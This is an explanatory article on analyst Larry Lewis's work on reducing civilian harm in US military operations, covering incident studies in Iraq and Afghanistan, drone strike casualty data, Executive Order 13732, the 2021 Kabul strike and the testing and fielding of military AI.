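# Larry Lewis on data, learning and accountability as tools against civilian harm

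## Learning from incidents in Iraq and Afghanistan, 2001 to 2013

Larry Lewis is an analyst at CNA, a US research organisation that works for the military, and specialises in how armed forces can reduce the harm they do to civilians. Lewis argues that a force does better when it records incidents, studies them together to find causes, changes how it operates and then checks whether the change worked, a cycle known as a learning loop. According to CNA's *Larry Lewis, Ph.D* page, Lewis holds a doctorate in quantum chemistry and spent about a decade leading studies for the Joint Staff's lessons-learned programme, which gathers what US forces discover in one operation for use in the next. By CNA's account, Lewis was then the State Department's senior adviser on civilian protection from 2015 to 2017 and had a main part in drafting a 2016 executive order on the subject.

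Civilian harm means death, injury or damage that military operations cause to civilians, their property or the services they depend on, while "civilian casualties" covers only the dead and injured. Collateral damage is harm to civilians from an attack on a real military target. Misidentification means attacking civilians after mistaking them for a military target. Accountability can mean investigating harm, acknowledging it, making amends, correcting the institution or, where the law requires it, punishing someone. Lewis's work in this period dealt mainly with correcting the institution.

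When a military receives a report of harm, it may open an incident assessment to determine whether the harm happened and who caused it. A cross-incident study, which Lewis often just calls an "assessment", compares many incidents to find common causes and practical remedies. For example, comparing many checkpoint shootings can show that drivers misread a warning, where an inquiry into a single shooting might establish only that the driver ignored it. In Afghanistan, soldiers tried to stop cars with green laser dazzlers, and civilians took green as a signal to proceed.

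### From friendly fire to checkpoints

The method grew out of research on friendly fire, which caused a significant share of US casualties in the 1991 Gulf War. CNA analysts reconstructed simulated friendly-fire incidents from live exercises and compared them over time, as Lewis and Ilachinski recounted in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022). In 2003 the analysts applied the technique to real cases in Iraq. One had also harmed civilians, and the reconstruction revealed causes that nobody had understood. The pilot had information about a real threat but linked it to the wrong location, where there were civilians and friendly troops.

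Iraq was also where the military first collected its own casualty data. Soldiers at checkpoints and in convoys were firing on vehicles that looked threatening, in what the military calls escalation-of-force incidents. The US-led command began counting civilian casualties from these incidents in 2004 and recorded more than 500 in the first half of 2005. Commanders changed tactics and procedures in mid-2005, and the number dropped significantly. CNA analysed the records only afterwards and found, among other things, that soldiers tended to open fire at distances far greater than self-defence required. The drop is therefore evidence for the value of counting and command attention, but it is little evidence about the value of studying incidents together.

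### Orders without causes

Counting of civilian casualties began late in Afghanistan. General Tommy Franks, who led the 2001 invasion, told reporters "we don't do body counts". Type Investigations' *America's Afghan Victims* (2013) treated the remark as typical of official indifference. President Hamid Karzai first complained publicly about civilian casualties in 2005. At his government's request, the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition, adopted the "Karzai 12", a set of rules for approving operations. ISAF's commander, General Dan McNeill, issued a tactical directive on the use of force in 2007, and his successor, General David McKiernan, issued several more.

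Lewis judged that none of the earlier directives worked. He argued in *Improving Lethal Action* (2014) that commanders had stated their intent without knowing what caused the casualties, so the directives gave troops little they could use. The evidence for this failure is thin, and comes more from the continuing run of notorious incidents than from reliable casualty figures. In his paper on the decade's lessons for the Joint Staff's Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis division, *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), Lewis dated the first reliable Afghan figures to 2009, the eighth year of the war. ISAF had set up its tracking effort only in late 2008, originally to rebut outside allegations.

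US airstrikes on 4 May 2009 forced a change. Aircraft supporting Afghan and coalition troops bombed the area around Gerani, a village in Bala Balouk district, and killed at least 26 civilians by the US estimate that Lewis cited in a report for CNA (2018). Investigators for U.S. Central Command (2009) concluded that nobody would ever determine the precise toll. General Stanley McChrystal took command of ISAF the next month and made protecting the population a priority. His July 2009 directive differed little in substance from its predecessors, but he and his subordinate commanders pressed it much harder. Units began placing snipers in advance to reduce the need for bombs or artillery, and used surveillance before an operation to learn what normal civilian activity looked like.

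Legal training alone had not prepared troops to prevent civilian casualties. Before 2009, instruction on the subject often consisted of a lawyer's briefing on the rules. The law of armed conflict requires feasible precautions, meaning practical steps to spare civilians, but it permits civilian harm that is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. In *The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm*, Kolenda, Reid and colleagues (2016) judged that ISAF caused the vast majority of its civilian harm while operating within that law. A force trying to reduce civilian harm therefore had to examine lawful incidents as well as violations.

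Lewis and Sarah Sewall of Harvard University completed the Joint Civilian Casualty Study in August 2010. General David Petraeus, who had succeeded McChrystal that summer, called it "the first comprehensive assessment of the problem of civilian protection", according to Just Security's *Larry Lewis* page. Human Rights Watch had already urged tighter conditions on airstrikes called in by troops under fire, but Sewall and Lewis had the military's own records. They found a shortcoming that had persisted through four versions of the tactical directive, and Petraeus's staff corrected it in the next one. Its exact nature was still classified in 2014. It may have concerned a pattern that Lewis and Ilachinski later described, in which forces had grown careful about bombing compounds but still struck gatherings of people in the open.

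### How the studies worked

The analysis drew on a spreadsheet in which ISAF's tracking staff recorded each incident's date, time and place, the unit involved, the type of operation, the number of casualties and other details useful for spotting trends. CNA analysts periodically reviewed and corrected the entries.

Casualty totals could mislead when the number of operations changed. Lewis gave the example of a period in which casualties fall by 10 percent while operations fall by 50 percent, so casualties per operation rise by 80 percent. Analysts therefore also calculated how often operations harmed civilians and how many each harmful incident killed or injured. Checkpoint shootings caused about one casualty when they involved people on foot and about two when they involved a vehicle. Airstrikes tended to cause more.

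To find causes, the team reconstructed individual incidents from operational records and, where available, information from journalists and civil society. The most valuable documents were usually the investigations that commanders ordered, because the investigators had interviewed the US personnel involved. But those investigators were trying to establish culpability and examined causes unevenly. By reading many files together, the team could identify factors that had seemed insignificant in any single file.

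In 2010 the UN mission in Afghanistan, UNAMA, asked ISAF to set up a body that would investigate every incident and report on it publicly. The cross-incident studies gave commanders findings they could act on, but many of those findings stayed classified, so the public could not see them.

In a 2011 study the team analysed several hundred incidents, sorted them by type of operation (airstrikes, checkpoints, artillery fire, vehicle movements), and identified the main causes and recommended changes for each type. ISAF altered its operations in early 2012 in response. US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the region, quickly supplied more of a weapon the team had recommended. Training centres in the United States received the findings for their pre-deployment courses, and team members helped write a handbook for soldiers.

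Some civilian casualties had surprising causes. Forces had stopped firing warning shots because a few had hit civilians. Analysis showed that this took away one of the few ways soldiers could warn people, and that civilian casualties had risen on balance. Artillery crews followed a doctrine written for conventional battle. They aimed the first rounds beyond the target, away from friendly troops, and then adjusted back towards it. In a town, those first rounds could land on civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski recommended that crews with no friendly troops nearby look for civilians first and aim the opening rounds to the side of the target away from them.

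The team kept measuring, and in January 2011 the monthly figures showed that rates of civilian harm were rising in several types of operation. CNA alerted ISAF to the trend and the factors behind it. ISAF made changes, and the rates and numbers came back down.

### Misidentification and the Uruzgan strike

Incident data showed that misidentification caused about half of all US-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan. US forces had assumed that they mostly harmed civilians who happened to be near a genuine target. The two problems need different remedies, because a smaller or more accurate bomb can reduce collateral damage but does not protect civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for the enemy.

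The best-documented case is a strike in Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010, which Lewis reconstructed from the released military investigation. A US Special Forces team had landed with Afghan soldiers and police to search an area after daybreak. While waiting, the team received intelligence that enemy forces were about to attack. The crew of a Predator drone saw two SUVs driving towards the team's position and assumed they carried those forces.

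The Predator crew, at a base in Nevada, watched the vehicles for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, were joined by a third vehicle and ended up about 12 kilometres from the team. Imagery analysts in Florida were studying the same video. They could send text messages to the crew but had no direct link to the troops in Afghanistan. The team's higher headquarters in Kandahar could read the messages, but the team could not, so it relied on the drone crew to relay what the analysts saw.

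The crew altered the analysts' reports when relaying them to the team. The analysts reported children, whom they also described as adolescents, but the crew called them "teenagers" and later "military aged males". The analysts thought the vehicles were leaving the area, while the crew suggested that they might be flanking the team. The crew once told the team that the analysts had seen two weapons in a particular vehicle, which the analysts had not reported. Recorded remarks show that the crew were eager for a strike.

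After receiving further intelligence about a possible ambush, the team concluded that it faced an imminent threat and called for an attack. The helicopter pilots heard about weapons and military-age men but not about children. They fired missiles and then rockets, and stopped when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes, typical of Afghan women, running from the vehicles. The attack killed 23 civilians and wounded 12, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Afghan civilian deaths caused by allied forces rise* (2010); Lewis's 2018 account for CNA gives 23 casualties in all. The pilots radioed that they might have hit civilians, but the headquarters in Kandahar delayed its report to ISAF by many hours while it waited for confirmation.

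A human decision-maker was present at every stage, and more than one person held information that might have stopped the attack. Lewis proposed putting imagery analysts on the voice channel, so that a drone crew would not have to relay judgements it had no training to make. Lewis also proposed training crews in tactical patience, or taking time to verify a target when the situation allows, and teaching troops to pass on key details when they coordinate an airstrike. Lewis also traced the attack to the US rules of engagement, under which a threat could count as "imminent" without being immediate. This allowed the team to claim self-defence against vehicles that were miles and hours away. Lewis considered all these remedies provisional until analysts had checked them against a larger set of incidents.

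### Results and the "win-win" claim

Lewis and Ilachinski reported that civilian harm fell by 20 percent within the first year of the changes and kept falling afterwards. They did not give the counts behind that figure. ISAF's internal statistics, which the Los Angeles Times obtained, allow a partial check.

| Civilian casualties, first ten months of the year | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Killed by US and allied forces | 144 | 160 |
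| Wounded by US and allied forces | 296 | 235 |
| Killed and wounded together | 440 | 395 |
| Killed by fixed-wing aircraft | 54 | 19 |
| Killed by attack helicopters | 3 | 37 |
| Killed and wounded by insurgents | 2,845 | 2,990 |

Total casualties fell by 10 percent, but deaths rose by 11 percent. The Uruzgan strike alone may account for the rise in deaths. If ISAF's count included all 23 people reported killed in that strike, deaths would have fallen from 144 to 137 without it. The period also covers only the first few months of Petraeus's directive, which Lewis credited with the largest improvement.

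Outside counts were higher than ISAF's. The UN put deaths from NATO bombing at 69 in the first half of 2010 alone, although it found a 64 percent drop from a year earlier, close to ISAF's 65 percent for fixed-wing aircraft. The Afghanistan Analysts Network's *Counting the Dead in Afghanistan* noted that ISAF counted only "what it sees" and had no presence in some provinces. ISAF also had particular difficulty accounting for casualties caused by special operations forces, according to Every Casualty's *How civilian casualties were “tracked” in Afghanistan*. Its data are more reliable for showing whether casualties rose or fell than for showing how many there were.

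Over a longer period, civilian deaths caused by ISAF fairly clearly declined. Kolenda and colleagues calculated that ISAF's share of civilian deaths fell from 39 percent in 2008 to 9 percent by 2012. However, a share can also fall because insurgents kill more people, and Kolenda had advised three ISAF commanders and helped design the reforms. *Recounting the Dead* (Shortland, Sari and Nader, 2019) gives more independent support. It used ISAF's data for 2010 to 2013 and found an overall decline that varied with the tactic. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's summary, *N. Shortland, H. Sari and E. Nader Recounting the dead*, close air support caused the largest proportion of deaths, and the lethality of airpower did not appear to decline. Lewis had reported fewer casualties per harmful airstrike after commanders improved their guidance. Both findings could be true if most of that reduction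 came before or during 2010, but it is unclear how long air operations kept improving.

Lewis also claimed in the 2013 paper that the available data suggested the measures were a "win-win", with no apparent loss of mission effectiveness and no increase in friendly casualties. This is plausible because better intelligence and coordination help a force find its enemy as well as avoid civilians, and a unit that attacks the wrong people has usually missed its intended target. According to Lewis, special operations forces that changed their methods between 2010 and 2012 succeeded more often and harmed fewer civilians. Shortland and colleagues cite separate research which found that, in an average-sized district, each ISAF incident with two civilian casualties led to one more insurgent attack over the next six weeks. RFE/RL reported that Jacob Shapiro, a Princeton professor who worked on that research,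 concluded that avoiding civilian casualties saves American lives.

Some soldiers complained that McChrystal's rules were too restrictive, and the military writer John Nagl held that they had limited units' ability to call for air support or artillery even under enemy fire. Petraeus's directive put more weight on protecting troops, and Nagl credited him with restoring firepower "to its proper place". The directive therefore incorporated the lessons of the Joint Civilian Casualty Study while partly restoring the use of firepower. If civilian casualties fell under it, that is consistent with Lewis's view that well-informed guidance matters more than strict guidance, but the figures cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

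Lewis compared the same war before and after the reforms, but had no similar force without them as a control. Tens of thousands of additional troops arrived in those years and pushed into areas that insurgents dominated. Tactics changed on both sides. Reporting also improved, which would tend to raise the recorded toll and hide part of any real decline. Dividing casualties by the number of operations accounts for the pace of the war, but Lewis and Ilachinski acknowledged that the rate also depends on the terrain, the enemy's tactics and the kind of operation. The same factors can affect friendly losses. The reforms probably reduced civilian harm, though by an uncertain amount. The evidence for the "win-win" claim is weaker, since Lewis saw no downside in the data but data of this kind could easily have missed one.

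### Lessons that did not travel

The improvement in Afghanistan, whatever its size, did not extend to other operations. When NATO began its air campaign over Libya in 2011, the participants had not received ISAF's lessons on airstrikes. Similarly, US forces had learned about checkpoint shootings in Iraq by 2005, but those lessons did not appear to reach Afghanistan, where soldiers faced the same problem. Practices for responding to harm, such as prompt apologies and condolence payments, had also taken years to develop, and the United States had not written them into policy for use elsewhere.

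Lewis argued that progress in Afghanistan had come when senior officers in ISAF and on the Joint Staff took responsibility for civilian harm, but their mandate covered only that war, and nobody held the same responsibility for US operations as a whole. The Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis paper therefore recommended a permanent advocate for the issue within the US military, and legal authority for commanders to compensate civilians without admitting liability. It also recommended that the military keep its best procedures for tracking civilian casualties "on the shelf", so that it could start counting on the first day of the next war.

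## Drone strikes, investigations and accountability, 2013 to 2021

### Comparing drones with manned aircraft

Lewis also used the Afghan data to compare drone strikes with strikes by conventional aircraft. In June 2013 he completed a study for the Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis division, which found that drone strikes in Afghanistan between mid-2010 and mid-2011 were more likely to harm civilians. The Guardian journalist Ackerman (2013) quoted its unclassified summary, which described drone strikes as "an order of magnitude more likely to result in civilian casualties per engagement". This contradicted a common belief among US officials and some academics, who called drone strikes "surgical" because drones carry precise weapons and can watch a target for hours. President Barack Obama had said in May 2013 that conventional aircraft and missiles were far less precise than drones and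 likely to cause more civilian casualties.

The figure is a rate of harmful incidents, not a total of casualties, although Ackerman also reported it as ten times more casualties. If, hypothetically, drones harmed civilians in 10 of 200 attacks and manned aircraft in 10 of 2,000, the drones' rate would be ten times higher even though both caused the same number of incidents. Public accounts of the study do not give the real numbers of attacks and incidents, so outsiders cannot recalculate the ratio.

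Lewis attributed the difference to how forces used drones. In the 2018 report for CNA, he pointed to complicated command arrangements and to barriers that kept information from the people who needed it. He also argued that good sensors and precise weapons had made forces complacent, so they adopted inadequate targeting procedures. In *Changing of the Guard* (2013), Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, then director of the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict, wrote that drone operators and analysts had little training in how to avoid harming civilians. More training would have taken time away from missions when commanders were asking for more drones. Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013) noted that the number of drone strikes rose dramatically during the months Lewis studied.

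Lewis's published descriptions do not show whether the two kinds of aircraft flew comparable missions. Jets often supported troops in a firefight, when the enemy had revealed its position by shooting. If drone crews more often had to judge from video alone whether people were hostile, some of the gap would reflect the task rather than the aircraft or its crew. But pilots supporting troops under fire also have less time to check for civilians, which would make jet strikes more dangerous to them. Sorting incidents by the aircraft that fired can also hide a drone crew's role. In the Uruzgan strike, a few months before the study period, helicopters fired after a drone crew gave faulty reports.

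Lewis limited the result to that period and operational context. The result is weak evidence that drones are generally more dangerous to civilians than manned aircraft, but it better supports his narrower point that a precise weapon does not keep harm low when the people using it have the wrong information.

### Disputed deaths in Pakistan

The United States was also using drones in Pakistan, where it had few people on the ground and published no casualty totals. In a 2014 study that reappeared in his book with Diane Vavrichek, Lewis compared outside casualty counts from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British media organisation, and the New America Foundation, a US think tank. Both relied mainly on news reports. New America had a separate category for people of unknown status. Lewis counted them as civilians because the law of armed conflict presumes that a person is a civilian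 when there is doubt.

| Drone strikes in Pakistan, 2004 to 2013 (minimum estimates) | Bureau of Investigative Journalism | New America | New America, unknowns counted as civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 383 | 370 | 370 |
| Civilians killed | 416 | 258 | 456 |
| Strikes that killed civilians | 75 | 32 | 75 |
| Share of strikes that killed civilians | 20% | 9% | 20% |

Official statements implied far fewer deaths. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in 2013 that the yearly number had typically been in single digits. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said in June 2011 that there had been no collateral deaths for many months. Yet that March, a drone had struck a gathering that Pakistani authorities described as a meeting of elders to settle a dispute over a mine. Pakistan compensated the families of 39 people killed there, according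 to Lewis and Holewinski.

In *Rethinking the Drone War*, Lewis and Vavrichek (2016) explained how a military could sincerely report too few civilian deaths. A force that mistakes civilians for fighters will record the dead as fighters, and video from the air seldom corrects the error. In July 2008, for example, US aircraft bombed a group walking to a wedding in the Afghan district of Deh Bala. A spokesman denied that any civilians had died, but a later US inquiry confirmed dozens of civilian casualties. Lewis and Holewinski wrote that in Afghanistan, initial US estimates tended to be too low and independent estimates too high.

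The share of drone strikes in Pakistan that killed civilians fell from about two-thirds before 2008 to about 14 percent from 2010 onward. Drones were used throughout, so the drop is consistent with Lewis's view that methods matter more than the aircraft. Lewis judged that the rates in Pakistan were still significantly higher than those for similar operations in Afghanistan, but cautioned that the two countries were not necessarily comparable.

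### Executive Order 13732

In July 2016 the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13732* (2016), which Lewis had helped to draft, made many of these ideas presidential policy. The order covered all US agencies that use force abroad. Section 2 drew on the lessons Lewis had compiled for the Joint Staff in 2013. It directed agencies to study risks to civilians and whether their precautions worked. When investigating an incident, they were to consider credible information from all sources, including non-governmental organisations. The order also directed them to acknowledge US responsibility for civilian casualties and offer condolences, which could include payments.

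Section 3 required a public report each year on strikes against terrorist targets outside the main war zones, with estimates of the combatants and civilians killed. The report also had to address, where feasible, why official figures differed from credible outside ones. Section 4, which Lewis first drafted, required White House staff to convene agencies periodically to examine casualty trends and consider improvements. This process was modeled on the monitoring that had detected the rise in Afghan casualties in January 2011.

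The order required agencies to carry out Section 2 only as far as their missions allowed. Participants in the Section 4 meetings could not discuss specific incidents, which stayed with the chain of command, and the White House did not have to publish the meetings' findings. The order also created no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13862* (2019) revoked Section 3 and left the rest in force. The stated reason was that Congress now required the Pentagon to report civilian casualties every year. In an article for Just Security that month, Lewis agreed that the Pentagon's part of the old report had become largely redundant. The new reports were in some ways better, since they included the wounded and gave figures by region. But they left out strikes by other agencies, such as the CIA, and estimates of combatant deaths.

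Lewis was more concerned about Section 4. He inferred from the sharp rise in civilian casualty rates in Iraq and Syria in 2017 that nobody was monitoring trends as the order required. By 2021 he said outright that the government had never acted on the section. A rise in casualties cannot prove that no meetings took place, so his claim rests largely on his knowledge as a former official.

### Can a military learn from low counts?

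By Lewis's account, the campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria began well, and from the first day forces used methods from Afghanistan. It later moved into dense cities, where local partners wanted rapid progress. By the end of 2018 the US-led coalition had launched 31,406 airstrikes and acknowledged 1,139 civilian deaths. In PBS NewsHour's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS*, Lewis discussed the death count as a probable undercount. Aircrews could not see who was inside a building before or after they bombed it. In Afghanistan, 100,000 troops had been available to visit strike sites, but in Iraq and Syria the coalition rarely had anyone to send.

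Other official figures were also low. Cambridge Blog's *Why Does Counting Civilian Casualties Matter* (2019) reported that outside monitors' figures for 2017 and 2018 were well over double the Pentagon's. The first report under Section 3 put civilian deaths from counterterrorism strikes since 2009 at between 64 and 116, while outside groups counted more than 250, according to Vinopal's *How Trump changed the Obama-era rule on reporting civilian airstrike deaths* (2019).

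These gaps are a problem for Lewis's method, which depends on recorded incidents. Lewis told Vinopal that a serious effort to learn from mistakes mattered even more than the count. He and the legal scholar Ryan Goodman addressed the problem more fully in Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* (2018). They attributed low counts to a failure to notice civilians, since a military that misses them before an attack is also likely to miss them afterwards. In March 2017, for example, a US airstrike in Mosul killed 105 civilians the attackers did not know were there.

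Before many attacks, planners estimate how many civilians a weapon is likely to harm. Lewis and Goodman pointed out that the military had never checked its estimating method against the results of real strikes. They proposed doing so, noting that the check might also show where planners were too cautious. But if the counts after strikes are too low, the corrected estimates will be too low as well, and commanders will keep underestimating the danger. Lewis therefore wanted the military to combine its video and intelligence with what journalists and aid groups found on the ground.

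That would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the missing incidents probably differ from the recorded ones. People under rubble and people wrongly recorded as fighters are the easiest to miss, so a study of known incidents may understate the causes of their deaths. The Afghan findings are less prone to this error than any from Iraq and Syria, because troops in Afghanistan could more often check what had happened.

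Missing information did not explain all of the harm. In addition to the legal limits, commanders worked under a "noncombatant casualty value", a cap on the civilian casualties they could accept in a strike. The military raised the cap in late 2016. Lewis told PBS NewsHour that it was logical to expect more casualties as a result, and that he knew of strikes where forces had expected to harm civilians and attacked because the number fell below the cap. Better analysis can inform decisions about how many deaths to accept, but it can't replace them.

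### Accountability and the Kabul strike

Lewis uses "accountability" mainly to mean the duties of a military as an institution. It should take credible outside reports seriously instead of immediately denying them, acknowledge harm and make amends, and answer for failing to correct problems it already knows about. This last duty became his main theme after a US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021.

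US forces were evacuating Kabul's airport, where an Islamic State attack had killed many people three days earlier. Intelligence personnel followed a white Toyota for eight hours because they believed its driver, Ezmarai Ahmadi, was an Islamic State militant planning another attack. Ahmadi worked for a humanitarian organisation. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The military at first thought it had seen secondary explosions, which would have suggested a bomb in the car. A New York Times video investigation helped reveal what had happened.

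Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the official inquiry and blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found that this bias had also produced the mistaken report of secondary explosions. The team controlling the strike had not told others that it was about to fire. A warning might have prompted someone to supply more information or ask for a delay. Common Dreams (2021) reported that Said called the strike "an honest mistake" and ruled out criminal conduct and negligence. He also called it "very unique" and warned against drawing conclusions about drone strikes in general. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticised the findings as too narrow for that reason.

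Lewis disputed that the strike was unique. In Just Security's *Hidden Negligence*, he wrote that he had analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm since 2007 and had seen the same failures many times. The children were apparently outside the drone's field of view when it fired. Crews in Afghanistan had met this problem years earlier, because they tended to zoom in for the attack. They had solved it by zooming out just before firing, or by having a second aircraft or a person on the ground watch the surroundings. CNN also reported that the CIA had seen children at the site but could not warn the operators in time.

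Ahmadi had also visited an office of a US-funded aid organisation that day. Lewis argued that the office's location should have been in the systems the military uses to avoid hitting humanitarian sites, but that targeting staff tend to consult information about threats rather than civilians. He conceded that it was difficult to know exactly what had happened. His case for a pattern is plausible, but it depends heavily on incident files that the public cannot read.

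Lewis called the pattern "negligence". Said had used the word about the people who carried out one strike, but Lewis was describing the Defense Department's conduct over two decades. Both men could be right, because a crew can make an understandable mistake that its institution should have made less likely.

Lewis listed several ways the department had failed to act. Admiral Michael Mullen had set up a Joint Staff working group on civilian casualties in 2009, but the Joint Staff disbanded it once casualties in Afghanistan fell. A 2018 Joint Staff review, based largely on interviews with military personnel, denied that misidentification was a problem. Lewis and Holewinski wrote a dissenting footnote citing data to the contrary. Congress had required the Pentagon to put a senior official in charge of the issue, but the Pentagon gave the job to someone with many other duties. After the Kabul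 strike, Lewis and Holewinski offered to advise the investigation and got no reply.

Lewis wanted investigators to come from outside the chain of command and to work with experts on civilian harm. He had never seen such experts included in an inquiry into a specific incident. He also asked Congress to set aside money. Congress already spent more than $10 million a year on the Leahy law, which deals with abuses by foreign forces that receive US aid, and Lewis argued that preventing harm by US forces deserved more.

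### RAND's assessment

Early in 2022, RAND, a US research organisation, published a larger study of the Pentagon's procedures, which was independent of the Pentagon. In *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, McNerney, Tarini and colleagues found inconsistent procedures and systemic weaknesses that undermined the military's ability to limit harm to civilians, according to the German broadcaster DW. Lewis was one of the study's six authors, so its agreement with him is not separate confirmation.

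According to RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), each command kept its data on its own spreadsheets. One officer knew from experience that data were missing but could not tell how much. In one case, officials could not open a damage assessment because it was on a classified network they could not access. In another, the military had replaced the system that stored its video, and an official had to fly to another country to watch the footage. These problems would make it hard for even a willing analyst to compare incidents. DW reported that the defence secretary was acting on the study's recommendations, which fed into the Pentagon's action plan later that year.

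### Learning and legal responsibility

Critics of the "honest mistake" verdict worry that a military that treats each wrongful killing as a lesson may never ask whether someone broke the law. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a law article that discusses the Kabul strike, notes that people usually accept such events as sad but inevitable. It asks whether killing a civilian by mistake can ever be a crime, and when a state is responsible even if no individual is guilty. Learning and legal accountability can also conflict, since soldiers who fear punishment have reason to withhold the details that analysts need.

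Lewis answered parts of this concern. In the 2018 report for CNA, he wrote that under the law only intentional acts or serious negligence can be war crimes, not ordinary human error. He and Goodman stressed that they were not accusing the military of unlawful strikes. Lewis also argued that the government could start reducing civilian deaths in Pakistan at once, without waiting for lawyers to settle whether the drone campaign there was legal.

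These replies separate learning from legal responsibility, but they do not explain how to keep learning from displacing it. In his article on the Kabul strike, Lewis called for money, leadership and better inquiries, and did not discuss whether anyone should be punished. His evidence could still support a legal argument that he did not make himself. If commanders knew that a particular failure kept killing civilians and did not correct it, the next death would be harder to excuse as an honest mistake.

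## Testing, fielding and learning from military AI, 2017 to 2022

In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, but international debate focused on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Lewis, then director of CNA's centre for autonomy and AI, told UN talks in April 2018 that human intervention at the "trigger pull" would not eliminate the risks of such weapons, according to CNA's *Latest News* (2018). He saw human control as covering the whole targeting process, from planning and training to the decision to fire. In 2018 and 2019 he applied the learning loop from Afghanistan both to autonomous weapons and to AI that only helps people choose targets.

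### Why ordinary testing falls short

Before the US military fields a weapon, it tests whether the weapon works and is safe enough, a process called test and evaluation. In *AI and Autonomy in War*, Lewis (2018) explained that this process suits deterministic systems, which follow fixed rules and always respond to the same input in the same way. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from patterns in data, so even its designers cannot fully predict how it will respond to a new scene. In *AI Safety*, a plan for the US Navy, Lewis (2019) gave the example of image-recognition software that misclassifies an object after someone alters a few pixels, a weakness that had surprised even leading experts.

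Some systems also keep learning after the trials, so the version in the field may differ from the one that passed. A developer can prevent this by freezing the software, but the enemy's tactics and the behaviour of civilians will still change. Lewis added that an autonomous system may operate out of contact with its commanders. In ordinary operations people often correct misunderstandings by talking to each other, but an isolated system may act before anyone can correct its mistake. Lewis called for new test methods but said little about what they should be.

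US policy addresses part of this problem. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous weapons and requires senior officials to review some types. Lewis wrote in August 2018 that no system had yet met the conditions for such a review. The January 2023 version requires realistic tests of hardware and software, including tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. If a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, the military must test it again to confirm that it still works as intended and retains its safety features. However, the directive sets no maximum error rate, and retesting will not reveal faults that the test method cannot detect.

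### Keeping the data

Militaries also need data to train AI. Lewis observed that they often fail to record or keep the operational data they generate. The data they keep may be in proprietary formats or on PowerPoint slides, which software cannot easily use. He recommended a policy that prioritized collecting and storing data, along with work to label it and check it for bias.

The same records would help analysts study incidents after the military fields a system. But software trained on records that wrongly list civilians as fighters may repeat the mistake. Storing more data would not solve this unless someone also corrected the labels with evidence from the ground.

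### The Patriot shootdown and appropriate trust

On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot air-defence unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Lewis reconstructed the incident in his March 2018 paper for CNA. The F/A-18 was one of two jets returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad. An early-warning aircraft had reported them as friendly, but the Patriot system did not connect that report with its own radar tracks. It classified the lead jet as a ballistic missile heading for the area the unit was defending. The operator had not been monitoring the available information about the jets and did not check the track before ordering the launchers into "operate" mode. The system fired automatically a few seconds later.

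People had missed earlier chances to prevent the shootdown. Planners had not set up corridors for returning aircraft, and the Patriot unit did not tell higher headquarters that it was about to fire, though headquarters might have known more.

In his two later papers, Lewis wrote instead that the operator approved the system's recommendation to fire. The remedy depends on which account is right, because an operator who approves a target needs training to question the machine, while one who only changes the mode may also need a clearer warning of what the machine will do next. The shootdown is good evidence that people can rely too heavily on machines. But the Patriot was an automated system applying preset criteria, as Lewis acknowledged, so the case is of little use in working out how to test a system that learns.

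Too little trust can also cause problems. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some units kept using familiar weapons and surveillance equipment when better equipment was available. Lewis wanted operators to have "appropriate trust", meaning they rely on a system only as far as its performance in a particular setting justifies. The Army had encouraged this by training units on new equipment before they deployed, including at its National Training Center. Lewis recommended exercises in which operators use a system and then see measurements of how well it performed. He expected operators to need more of this training for AI than for other equipment, over a wider range of scenarios, because AI's behaviour can change with the setting.

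### Crawl, walk, run

Lewis proposed a "crawl-walk-run" approach, in which militaries would introduce autonomous weapons in stages. They would start where civilians are rare or easy to tell apart from targets, such as under water or in air defence, then study the results and decide whether the weapons were suitable for harder settings. CNA's *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting* also recommended applying lessons from lower-risk uses to later ones.

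Lewis reasoned that a system's ability to recognise a target depends heavily on the setting. Software may be able to tell a hypersonic missile from an airliner by the way it moves, but it would have far more trouble telling an insurgent without a uniform from a resident who carries a gun for self-defence. He therefore wanted militaries to certify a weapon only for the settings in which it could make the necessary distinction.

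However, success in an easy setting may not predict success in a hard one. A weapon that never confuses a missile with an airliner may still fail to recognise a farmer. Knowledge about operators, communications and procedures is more likely to carry over. Easy settings also have their own dangers. The Patriot shootdown happened in air defence, which Lewis noted still carried a risk of friendly fire.

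### Comparing rates of mistaken attacks

For weapons already in use, Lewis proposed comparing how often autonomous and other weapons attack civilians or friendly forces by mistake. His study of drones and manned aircraft in Afghanistan had shown that a military could calculate such rates from its own records.

Lewis thought the result could have legal consequences. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to take feasible precautions when they choose their weapons. If autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes than the alternatives, using them might be a feasible precaution, and a state might even be obliged to use them. He offered this as a possible argument and acknowledged that the relative risk would not be easy to establish. For a fair comparison, the two kinds of weapon would have to perform similar missions, which was also a difficulty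 with the drone study. A lower rate per attack would not guarantee less harm overall either, because a cheap autonomous weapon might lead a military to attack more often.

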